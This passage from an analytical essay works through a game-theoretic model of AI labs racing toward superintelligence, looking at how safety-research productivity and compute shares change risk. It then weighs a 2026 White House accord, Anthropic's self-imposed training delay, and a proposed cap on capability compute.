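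| Learning rate, relative to baseline | Research share of racing labs | Risk if research stayed at 50% | Risk in the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 95% | 86% | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 51% | 59% |
| 2 | 95% | 32% | 44% |

Faster learning slows the labs at first, because each month of delay removes more of the danger ahead. Above the baseline, less danger is left to remove, and the labs speed up. In the last three rows, this speed-up cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. Monotone comparative statics does not provide these percentages or rule out a larger loss under other assumptions.

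A higher safety share has a similar effect. If every lab has to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, racing labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. If they had kept research at 50 percent, the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent (calculated here from Gan's formulas), so the extra research cancels about a quarter of the reduction. The labs stop at 75 percent only because safety takes the rest, leaving no compute for customers. Under a common rule, the same safety share would bring the risk down to 4.1 percent.

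The productivity of safety research therefore matters, but nobody knows how productive it is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same takeoff model to study a single lab and a regulator that promises to limit both the monthly hazard and the delay. The regulator can guarantee both limits only if it can rule out very low productivity, because the lab needs enough safety knowledge before the deadline.

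### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord does not limit how fast a company develops AI.

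Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race in his model. In the terms used here, the accord adds nothing to a lab's log payoff that depends on the research share, so the best share does not change. The audits can lower the risk only by increasing safety effort or making it more productive, and in both cases racing labs offset part of the gain. Even raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent leaves the risk at 53.6 percent.

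This reading assumes that the modeller fixes safety effort while each lab chooses its speed. Gan acknowledges that fixing safety effort matters. The payoff leaves out revenue from customers, so a lab free to choose its safety share would move all of its customer compute into safety research. An accord calling for more safety work would then add little. To study the accord, the model has to assume, without explanation, that labs would not do this work on their own.

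The accord could also affect speed in ways that the model leaves out. If controls and audits cost more when a lab does more research, each lab's log payoff loses a term that rises with x. With its rivals' choices held fixed, a lab would then never speed up (worked out here). One stated aim of the accord is to give customers confidence in the technology. If customers preferred labs with good audits, safety would improve a lab's chance of winning, and a lab would gain less by cutting corners to arrive early.

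The accord's practical effect depends on enforcement. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* says the accord is voluntary, imposes no penalties, names no supervising agency and does not specify what an auditor must test. But Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* reports the view that, because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission could act against companies that break them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December 2026, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027; none of the reported milestones concerns speed.

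UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic went further on its own and postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued that only a law would ensure widespread compliance. The delay shows that a higher safety standard can slow a lab. Models that treat safety effort and speed as separate choices leave out this link. Gan's result on unilateral restraint supports Amodei's preference for a law, but Gan simulated a permanently lower research share, so we can't infer from those simulations what a six-week delay would achieve.

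To limit speed directly, the AI Futures Project has proposed requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. Like any speed limit, this ceiling cannot raise a lab's best research share if its rivals' choices stay the same. By Gan's formula, a 5 percent share lengthens the takeoff to about 33 months (calculated here). He finds that holding every lab to that share would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, even if safety research stayed at 5 percent of compute.
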